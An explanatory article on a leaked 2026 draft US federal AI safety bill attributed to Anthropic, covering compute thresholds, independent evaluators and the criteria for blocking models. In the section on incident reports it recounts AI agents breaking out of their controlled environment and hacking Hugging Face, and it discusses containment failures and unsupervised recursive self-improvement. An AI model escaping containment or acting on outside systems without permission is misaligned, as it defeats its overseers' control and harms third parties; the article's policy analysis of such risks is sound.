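# Anthropic's 2026 draft federal AI safety bill: what it proposed and what the company said it would change

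## What is this draft bill, and how did it become public?

By mid-October 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, had given a few congressional offices a draft federal bill on the most powerful AI systems. Rijo (2026) summarised its main provisions in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. The Department of Commerce would regulate those systems. Developers would have to submit their models to outside evaluators every 180 days, and a federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. States could no longer impose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation.

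Politico reported on the draft bill on 16 October, and copies spread online over the following days. AI safety advocates objected that it was weaker than a bill already before Congress and would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic soon promised to revise part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Discussion drafts and introduced bills

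Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. Introduction gives the text a sponsor and a number, puts it on the public record, and normally sends it to a committee. The legal research group LawAI, writing about a different AI proposal, described a discussion draft as a text that nobody has introduced yet and that is meant to "spark a conversation and elicit feedback". A discussion draft has no legal standing, and anyone can write one. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups often offer congressional staff ready-made legislative language.

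The proposal LawAI had in mind followed the usual course. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by four other members, unveiled a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June 2026. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the sponsors wanted comments from industry, academia, civil society and the public before introducing a bill. The draft led to the FRONTIER Act; the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July, seven weeks after the draft.

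Anthropic's text was also a discussion draft. Obernolte and Trahan published theirs under their own names, while Anthropic gave its draft privately to selected congressional offices, with no member's name attached. Private dealings like this were common that autumn. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing an AI safety bill, and Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on its unreleased text. Anthropic went further by supplying the full text of a bill.

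### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption, and its effect depends on how Congress words the law. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, as with the federal minimum wage, which many states exceed. A federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. One statute can impose a ceiling on some subjects and leave others entirely to the states.

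In a public statement, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, cited the Atomic Energy Act and the federal rules for high-risk medical devices as familiar cases of preemption. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement at length. Preemption can also be temporary. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call noted that Trahan had already drawn heavy criticism for the idea.

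Whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling matters more for AI than for most subjects because the states acted first. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to be open about how they handle catastrophic risks, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York has the RAISE Act, and Illinois has SB 315. Anthropic's *Policy* lists all three among the laws the company has advocated for. Quartz reported in June that President Trump had signed an executive order providing for voluntary government access to models before release. A federal ceiling would displace state rules that already bind the companies and stop state legislatures from tightening them later, while a floor would do neither.

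### The Advanced AI Framework

The leaked draft grew out of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a June 2026 policy paper that proposed what governments should do in the near term about the gravest risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). The same day the paper came out, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published an essay that called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, which all have to meet binding safety rules.

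The proposed duties would apply to developers that meet two tests. They must develop models that take more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on what models can do might then make more sense. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* said the tests would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and possibly Meta.

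Four kinds of danger define what these developers would have to look for:

- biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could speed up or magnify any of the other three.

Developers would test their models against each of these and publish a summary of the results. They would also publish a safety framework, a document with test results for each significant new model, and a report on overall risk at least every six months. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to a government agency.

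Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic conceded that a mature evaluation industry does not yet exist and warned that companies could shop around for the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and it proposed "exploring a licensing system". A government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself.

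Anthropic was less definite about the power to stop a model. Its launch page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, speaks of giving governments legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, and press reports led with that. The framework itself agrees that such a power should exist, but sets out "possible approaches" where most other sections make recommendations. In the main design an agency would look for one of four failures:

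- the developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer's own risk assessment, or the independent one, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic listed several possible checks on the agency. Lawmakers could require it to sue for every remedy, with faster or provisional measures when a catastrophe is imminent. They could limit it to acting on the four listed failures and forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. They could also give developers a right to quick judicial review. Anthropic wrote that policymakers could combine these options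 as they chose and might start with a lighter version. Whoever turned the framework into a bill therefore had to make choices it had left open, and either a strict or a mild bill could be based on it.

Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Even then, it said, preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress has chosen to take over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. Any ambiguity should be resolved in favour of the states, and compliance with the federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law. The framework offers options on blocking and only explores licensing, so both its "strongest measures" and the point at which a federal law would satisfy the condition are open to interpretation.

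The second half of the framework covers public defences against biological and cyber attacks. In July, Anthropic said the framework met one of the company's earlier goals, which was to provide a roadmap for policymakers.

### From framework to leak

Cimino gave the fullest account of how the paper became a bill. He said Anthropic had promoted the framework's ideas for months and federal policymakers "wanted to know what this could look like in bill form". The company put the ideas into legislative language and shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices" that were working on the subject. He did not name the offices or date the requests. Amodei said in December that some offices had asked for the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), but he was also speaking for Anthropic, so his account does not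 independently support Cimino's.

The earliest firm date is 29 September 2026, when the draft was last edited, according to the document itself. On Friday 16 October, Politico cited three people with knowledge of the effort and reported that Anthropic's representatives had quietly pitched the draft to lawmakers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). "Pitched" suggests that the company took the initiative, whereas Cimino describes an answer to a request. Both can be true if some offices asked and Anthropic then took the text to others.

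Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters that day. But a company spokesperson confirmed the draft and defended it, saying that it included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino's longer statement, a few days later, put more emphasis on the draft being provisional.

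Accounts differ on how the full document became public. TechSpot wrote that Politico had obtained the confidential draft. Stanciuc wrote that Politico had published it, as did Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Rijo traced its wider circulation to a LinkedIn post by Luis Alberto Montezuma, who attached all 37 pages late on 19 October and credited the original story to Owen Dahlkamp of Politico Pro, the outlet's subscription service. The text was already circulating by then. Mowshowitz had written about the leaked draft on Saturday 17 October, Cimino referred to text "circulating this weekend", and Hashim's article, published earlier on the 19th than Montezuma's post, linked to a complete copy.

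### The document itself

Every page has a header with the words "Discussion Draft", "Privileged & Confidential" and "Attorney Work Product". Lawyers use the last phrase for papers they want to protect from disclosure in litigation, so the header suggests that lawyers prepared the text, though it does not name them. Rijo found no sponsor, bill number, committee or cover letter, and the word "Anthropic" appears nowhere in the 37 pages.

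The draft is unfinished. Section 2 is titled "Findings" but is empty, so the draft has no official statement of the problem it is meant to solve. Congress uses findings to record the facts and reasons behind a law, and courts sometimes consult them when a provision is unclear. The three bracketed options for the short title are "TBD", the Artificial Intelligence Evaluation, Governance, and Incident Safety Act (AEGIS Act), and the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act of 2026. Most of the text refers to the regulator by a bracketed placeholder, "Enforcement Authority", although the definitions assign that role to the Department of Commerce. Penalty amounts, time limits and a sum for funding are also bracketed or blank, so any fine or deadline that commentators cite from the draft may be a placeholder. The draft is more settled on who evaluates, who asks a court to act, and which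 state laws it would override, and most of the criticism concerned this structure.

All of these details come from the document, and anyone with a copy can check them, but nothing in the file ties it to Anthropic. Rijo, who had not seen Politico's report, declined on 20 October to treat the text as a published Anthropic proposal and called it an unverified discussion draft. That caution was reasonable for someone working from the file alone, but the other evidence that the draft is Anthropic's is strong. Politico had three sources, a spokesperson defended the draft, and Cimino called its wording "our specific language". Both the file and Politico's account, as relayed by Reuters, describe evaluators who register with Commerce and a federal court in Washington that can suspend a model. Cimino said that "a version" had reached the press, so some offices may have received a different one.

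It is less clear how closely the text reflects what Anthropic wants. Cimino said that it "doesn't include everything we would ultimately like to see passed into law", partly because some of the company's ideas, such as the proposals in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, rejected this defence. He argued that everyone in Washington understands a circulated bill as a request and nobody expects it to describe an ideal law, so a company that offers one as a template has shown what it would settle for. His reading fits how legislation is drafted, since staff who receive finished language tend to start from it, and later negotiation builds on it. It also fits the spokesperson's first comment better than Cimino's account does. But the draft's empty sections and competing titles partly support Cimino,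 because they show that Anthropic was not asking any office to introduce these 37 pages as they stood.

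## Which companies and models would it cover, and what would they have to do?

The leaked draft bases its coverage on the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of the company behind it. According to Rijo, the draft defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. A frontier developer is anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained such a model or started to train one. All frontier developers belong to the lower tier, and a $500 million revenue test identifies the larger ones.

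According to Rijo's plain-language summary, "the biggest AI labs" would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents within days and pay outside experts to check their models. This suggests that the upper tier would have most of the duties. California's SB 53 divides duties between the same two tiers, using the same revenue figure. In California, every frontier developer has to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but only the large ones also have to write and publish a full safety framework.

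The lower tier departs from Anthropic's June framework, which exempted a company with little revenue and a modest research budget, however large its model. The leaked draft would classify the same company as a frontier developer.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, even if it keeps the model for internal use. The compute count includes integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by training with integer arithmetic. It also includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modification", so a model can start below the threshold and cross it later.

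### Where the compute lines fall

Developers and outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

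Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is slightly above the draft's threshold and far below the 10^26 operations at which SB 53 begins to apply. The table adds a smaller and a larger model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the draft's 10^25? | Above SB 53's 10^26? |
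|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 600 billion | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only these active parameters count under the rule. A model with a trillion parameters in total, 40 billion of them active, would need about 3.6 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which would put it below both thresholds.

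The estimate also leaves out everything after the first stage of training. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations in that stage and another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 makes it a frontier model under the draft, although the first stage alone would not have.

### What the lines mean for Claude

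In December, Anthropic released figures that show how much the choice of threshold matters. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* led with this figure. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

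The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relayed a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. If it left these out, it would be hard to compare with either legal line.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic can still be a frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold is enough. Kaplan said "most", not all, so some models may exceed it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26. But SB 53's duties for individual frontier models, such as the report required with each new one, would not apply to models below the threshold.

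The draft's lower threshold would cover every Claude model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Kaplan's statement does not establish how many there are, because it gives an upper limit but no lower one. backslashN quotes it as adding that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Still, the draft is stricter on coverage than California's law and would include powerful models that the state's definition misses. Anthropic (2025) accepted 10^26 as a starting point when it endorsed SB 53, but a year later that threshold was too high to cover most of the company's own releases.

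A lower threshold would only postpone the problem. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. Nesov, a commenter, guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods that became available in 2026 cut the requirement to a third, so a model of equal ability would now need about 10^26. Three gains of that size, counting this one, would bring the requirement down to 1.1 × 10^25, barely above the draft's line, and a fourth would take it below. Anthropic anticipated this in its framework, where it suggested that lawmakers might later need a threshold based on capabilities.

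### The burden on smaller and open-source developers

Critics of compute thresholds worry instead that, as hardware gets cheaper and training runs grow, a threshold that covers only a few very large companies today will cover many ordinary ones in a few years. Those companies may have no compliance staff, and developers who release their models for free may have no revenue to pay for evaluations.

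David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a related complaint on X in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it was trying to shape the rules to suit itself, and blamed it for state regulation that he said was damaging startups. His post was about state legislation and came a year before the draft leaked, so it is evidence of the general objection but doesn't address this bill.

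Forecasts support the premise that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that 103 to 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators using compute thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. It added that its projections probably undercount the models above an older threshold, because developers document smaller models less thoroughly.

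Raising the compute threshold would relieve small developers, but if capable models need less compute each year, as Kaplan's figures suggest, it would also exempt the models that a safety law is meant to cover. A single threshold cannot account for both the spread of computing power and the improvement of algorithms.

The usual answer is to use the compute threshold only as an initial filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use compute to detect models that may be risky, then examine them more closely through notification requirements, evaluations and risk assessments. The results can then inform which precautions a developer must take. The paper also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures.

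The draft's revenue test separates a startup with a large model from a company that sells AI on a large scale, which allows Congress to reserve the heavier duties for the large seller. But revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory might spend billions on research before it sells anything, and the June framework's alternative test of research spending would have covered it.

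The cost of computing power also limits how many small developers could cross the threshold. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments. That exceeds the budget of a hobbyist or a typical university group, but not of a well-financed startup. Any developer that offers such a model in Europe already has to track the same threshold, because the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with systemic risk, as Kumar and Manning note.

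Open-source developers have a better case when they adapt someone else's model. A small company might take an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to download, and fine-tune it for medical or legal work. The original training run may already have exceeded 10^25 operations, and the draft counts later modifications together with that run. If fine-tuning counts as training a frontier model, the company could become a frontier developer after a few days of inexpensive work. Congress could remove the doubt by setting a minimum amount of additional compute, below which modifying a model creates no new duties.

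### Planning, reporting and security

Developers covered by the draft would have to publish a safety plan describing how they test for catastrophic dangers, which results would worry them, and what precautions they would then take. Outsiders could then compare a company's conduct with its promises. California, New York and Illinois have similar requirements. The weakness is that developers would largely write their own standards. Hashim objects that the draft would never let the Commerce Department define what counts as a safe model, so a company with a vague or undemanding plan would be held to a lower standard than one with a strict plan.

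**Incident reports.** Companies would have a matter of days to report dangerous incidents, according to Rijo, though the draft's time limits are still provisional. Anthropic's framework had proposed 15 days. Outside evaluators would have a shorter deadline of 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent risk, according to Stanciuc.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody can therefore go unreported, even though it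 shows that the developer's controls failed. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed.

**Containment failures.** The Hugging Face case shows why a law might treat containment failures separately. A containment failure occurs when a model escapes the environment its developer meant to keep it in, or acts on outside systems without permission. The first such failure may do little damage and still be the best available warning of a worse one. A duty triggered by the failure itself, rather than by injuries or large losses, would give regulators that warning. Hashim counts the draft's handling of containment failure among its improvements on the FRONTIER Act.

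**Security protocols.** Hashim also approves of the draft's provisions on security inside AI companies. The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the file that holds its parameters. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for its training, and can remove the developer's safeguards. Neither the developer nor a court can then withdraw the copy, so security has to be in place before a theft, and a power to block a model's release can't replace it.

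**Automated AI research.** Hashim also considers the draft's treatment of automated research an improvement. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Much of this work happens inside companies, with models the public may never use, so rules that apply only at release would miss it. Kaplan writes that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because researchers are so uncertain about how to align AI with human intentions. Hashim cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who thought full recursive self-improvement might arrive as early as 2027.

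Regulators would need something to measure, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three candidates: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic voluntarily published a snapshot of its own figures, but other companies don't have to. If the law required companies to report the same figures, a regulator could compare them and notice a sudden change.

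Stanciuc lists three dangers that can justify blocking a model, the draft's strongest remedy: a bioweapon, a cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Automated research is not among them, although Anthropic's framework treated it as a fourth category of risk. A developer might have to address the danger of automated research in its plans and reports, but that danger might not give the government a separate ground for stopping the work.

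Hashim opposes the draft, so his praise for three of the five duties described here is worth taking seriously. His main complaints are about the rules for evaluators and the procedure for blocking a model, and he considers those faults much larger than the improvements.

### Penalties

The draft does not set final penalties for developers that break these rules, since the amounts are in brackets or blank. Anthropic's framework had been more specific about how to set them. It called for civil penalties linked to a company's global annual revenue, with larger ones for repeated violations, The Next Web reported in June.

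Other legislation shows how widely maximum penalties vary. The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June provided for penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says this limit applied to each violation, whereas the state laws cap total liability for an incident at $1 million to $3 million. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost up to $30 million under the June draft, at least ten times any of the state caps.

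A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, but 0.006% for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Delaying a major model by one day could cost the larger company more than the fine. A penalty of 1% of revenue would be $5 million for the smaller company and $500 million for the larger one. If Congress filled the draft's blanks with the state caps, fines alone would give the largest developers little reason to comply.

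## Who would check the models, and how independent would they be?

Because developers would write their own safety plans and file their own incident reports, the draft would have independent evaluators check them. These evaluators would register with the government, but the developers they assess would pay them.

### How an evaluation would work

Under the draft, an organisation that wanted to evaluate frontier models would first register with the Commerce Department. Registration is much weaker than licensing, in which an agency examines applicants before letting them work and can later withdraw the licence. Hashim found no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators in the text, and wrote that they can "self-certify".

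The evaluator would periodically assess both the developer and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which relays Politico's account. Testing a model means finding out what it can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, and whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get round them. Assessing a developer means finding out whether the company keeps the promises in its safety plan, who can access the model weights, and how staff use unreleased models. Access to the weights matters because a model that passes every test can still be dangerous if it is easy to steal.

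**Access.** Evaluators can find only what the developer lets them see. In the Advanced AI Framework, the June paper from which the draft grew, Anthropic wanted evaluators to have the developer's best models, its unredacted risk report and system cards (the documents that developers publish with new models), and reasonable answers to their questions. Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. These terms would bind nobody unless the statute included them.

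Some developers already allow this kind of access voluntarily. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The company supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Anthropic has since offered a METR team access similar to an employee's. A less willing developer could answer slowly and narrowly, and an evaluator without a legal right to more would have to accept that or end the review.

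Rijo reports that evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. A danger that appeared the day after an assessment could therefore go unassessed for almost six months. Between assessments, Commerce would depend on developers' incident reports, the transparency reports they publish with new models, and whistleblowers, whom the draft would protect.

Anthropic has supported a shorter interval in Massachusetts, where it broke with other technology companies by backing a proposal for independent evaluations every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. The state Senate passed an evaluation requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version has no such provision. Mendelsohn (2026) wrote in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the two chambers had until 5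 January to agree on a text.

The draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results", a phrase Bot Mutiny quotes from Politico. This condition is the draft's main known protection against biased assessments, and much of the criticism is that it covers too little.

### The 72-hour report

An evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment if it found an "imminent enumerated risk," the draft's term for a listed kind of danger that is close and large enough to justify blocking a model. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to block the model, since the report alone would not do so.

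The three-day deadline is less strict than it looks because it runs from the end of the assessment. Suppose an evaluator gets an alarming result in the second week of an eight-week assessment. Read literally, the draft would let it finish the remaining six weeks and then take three more days, so Commerce might not hear about an "imminent" risk until 45 days after the evaluator first saw it. A conscientious evaluator would report much sooner, as the rule allows, but the deadline is there for evaluators that wouldn't. Congress could instead start the clock when the evaluator concludes that the risk exists. The FRONTIER Act appears to do this, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

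An evaluator also can't report a danger it doesn't find. The reporting duty is therefore most useful when the evaluator has searched thoroughly, and the draft does little to ensure that it does.

### Why evaluators might compete to be lenient

Charlie Bullock of LawAI centred his criticism on this. Hashim quotes him as writing that, without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Bullock's argument holds even if no one takes a bribe or writes a false report, because the company under examination chooses its evaluator and can pick the one that suits it. Anthropic's own framework had called this "evaluator shopping".

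A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a developer's models have a serious problem in 30% of assessments. A strict evaluator always finds it. A lenient one runs fewer tests and finds it one time in six, so it reports a problem in only 5% of assessments. Each reported problem delays a product by a month, which costs the developer $100 million.

| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
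|---|---|---|
| Fee | $4 million | $1 million |
| Chance of reporting a problem | 30% | 5% |
| Expected cost of delay | $30 million | $5 million |
| Expected total cost | $34 million | $6 million |

Hiring the lenient evaluator saves the developer $28 million on average, and only $3 million of that comes from the lower fee. The strict evaluator would cost the developer more on average even if it charged nothing. Bullock mentions both leniency and price, but leniency matters far more in this example.

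Both contracts would comply with the draft, because each evaluator gets the same fee whatever it finds. The payment rule would forbid a bonus for a clean report or a refund after a bad one. But it applies to the fee for the current work, and an evaluator also cares about the next contract. On a 180-day cycle, five years of work for one developer means about ten assessments, so the lenient evaluator has roughly $10 million at stake in keeping its client, even if no contract mentions it. The same pressure arises if the evaluator hopes to sell the developer other services, such as security advice. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch had a similar doubt and could not see how the system would keep payments from influencing evaluations.

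### Would reputation or liability restrain them?

The example so far leaves out the harm a missed problem can also do to the developer, which is a reason to hire the strict evaluator. The lenient evaluator misses a real problem in 25% of assessments. If each miss cost the developer more than $112 million on average, the expected loss would exceed the $28 million saved by hiring the lenient evaluator, and the strict one would be the better choice. A company that worries about its customers, investors or conscience might well put the cost of a miss that high.

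This calculation gives bad results for catastrophic risks, however, because they are rare and most of the damage falls on other people. Suppose a missed problem leads to disaster one time in a hundred, and a disaster would cost the developer $5 billion. The expected cost of a miss is then $50 million, less than half of what would change the developer's choice. The public's losses might be many times larger, but the developer wouldn't pay for them unless a court ordered it to.

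Reputation is also a weak check, because an evaluator's mistakes may stay hidden for years. In the example, a lenient evaluator with one client would miss about five real problems in ten years. If each carried a 1% chance of disaster, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of finishing the decade without one, and its record would then look as good as the strict evaluator's. Published reviews would help, because other experts could judge the quality of the work without waiting for an accident. The framework asked for reviews that covered the rigour of the developer's analysis and whether its redactions were justified.

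A well-funded evaluator still has reason to protect its reputation, and it can afford to refuse a client who wants an easy review. METR, for example, announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But a developer that wants a lenient assessment can pass over careful evaluators, and it needs to find only one organisation willing to provide it.

Anthony Cimino said the draft preserves the role of state common law on liability, so victims of a disaster might try to sue the evaluator as well as the developer. They would normally have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care and fell below a reasonable professional standard. With no official standard and a young profession, an evaluator could argue that it had done what others in the field do. An evaluator might also have very little money. A firm with $10 million in assets can lose at most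 $10 million, whether the damage is $20 million or $20 billion, so it has little reason to spend heavily on avoiding the larger figure. Compulsory insurance could change this, since an insurer facing large claims would want to know how the evaluator works before covering it.

### What financial auditing suggests

In finance, companies commonly pay the firms that check them. American public companies pay their auditors, and for most of the twentieth century the accounting profession largely policed itself. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, investigators found that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. Congress still let companies pay their auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to register audit firms, set standards for their work, inspect them and punish bad practice. The Act also limited the consulting that auditors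 could sell to the companies they audit, and it made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, instead of the executives whose accounts the auditors check.

Investors rely on audits that companies pay for, which weakens the simplest objection to the draft, that an evaluator can't be independent if the developer pays it. But Congress decided that those audits needed a regulator with power over the auditors. The draft borrows registration from that system but lacks the standards or licensing that would make registration effective. The FRONTIER Act seems to draw more on financial regulation. It would license evaluators and have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, report every year on whether they remain independent of the AI industry, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

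AI evaluators would also have a harder job than accountants. An auditor can check a company's stated cash balance against the bank's records, but there is no comparable record of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. If an evaluator tries to draw out a dangerous ability and fails, that may only mean they didn't try the right method. Because honest evaluators could disagree, a lenient one would be hard to identify.

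### The case for starting without standards

Anthropic might answer that the evaluation industry is too young for anyone to know what the standards should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar point about a plan that OpenAI published eight days before Anthropic's, concluding that most of what the plan needed to work, including the institutions that would carry out the assessments, had yet to be built. If Congress required a licence from the first day and only two organisations qualified, developers might wait months for an assessment. Early rules could also commit everyone to tests that soon become obsolete.

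The state of evaluation science is a good reason to begin with modest or provisional requirements, but a weaker reason to have none, especially as the draft would not let Commerce add standards later. Some requirements don't depend on that science, such as having evaluators disclose who funds them and whether their staff own shares in the developer. Anthropic's own framework suggested both disclosures, along with a waiting period before people move between an evaluator and a developer.

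Security is another concern. Evaluators may handle versions of a model with the safeguards removed, which would be valuable to a thief. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If one of the field's best-known evaluators attracts attackers, a new firm that has certified its own competence probably will too. The framework would have required evaluators to protect themselves in proportion to the access they receive.

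The framework also proposes a common fund and random assignment. Every developer would contribute to the fund, which would pay the evaluators' fees, so developers would no longer pay evaluators directly. But if developers could still choose their evaluator, the lenient firm in the example would keep winning work, mostly because it avoids delays. Under random assignment, developers could not pick the lenient firm, and a strict firm would not lose work by finding problems. Random assignment could still give a dangerous model to a weak evaluator, so it needs a minimum standard or rating, such as the one Anthropic proposed, to decide which evaluators are eligible. After the leak, Cimino said the company wanted to make clearer that states would keep a role in setting evaluator standards.

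### The government's view inside the company

Mowshowitz doubts that Commerce could easily find things out for itself, which would make the choice of evaluator more important. He argues that the evaluator the developer picks is likely to provide "the only eyes the government will have inside the lab" when officials decide whether to act against a model.

Besides the evaluator, the government could learn about dangers from employees who come forward, from the critical safety incidents developers would have to report, and from its own testers, whom some companies voluntarily let examine models before release. But these sources all leave gaps before an accident. Incident reports come from the company itself after something has gone wrong, and a whistleblower has to notice the danger and accept the personal risk of reporting it. The evaluator may be the only outsider with a legal duty to look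 for danger before an accident and tell Commerce about it.

A lenient assessment could miss a danger and also help the developer in court. Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the model was dangerous, and the developer could reply that a registered independent evaluator had found no imminent risk. To prove that the evaluator had been careless, officials would need evidence from inside the company that the evaluator itself was supposed to collect.

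## How much danger would justify stopping a model?

Even if Commerce could prove that a model was dangerous, the danger would have to be of a particular kind. The draft would let the government block a model only for an "imminent enumerated risk". Stanciuc, following Politico, gives four conditions:

- the risk is foreseeable;
- the risk is imminent;
- it threatens more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or more than $1 billion in damage;
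- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

A danger that met only three of these conditions would not be enough. The evaluator's 72-hour report depends on the same term, so an evaluator that found a grave but distant danger would not have to send one either.

### The wording of the test

"Foreseeable" is the easiest condition to meet. In law it generally covers harm that a reasonable person in the developer's position would anticipate, even if nothing like it has happened before. If, during testing, a model guided a novice through making a pathogen, misuse would be foreseeable.

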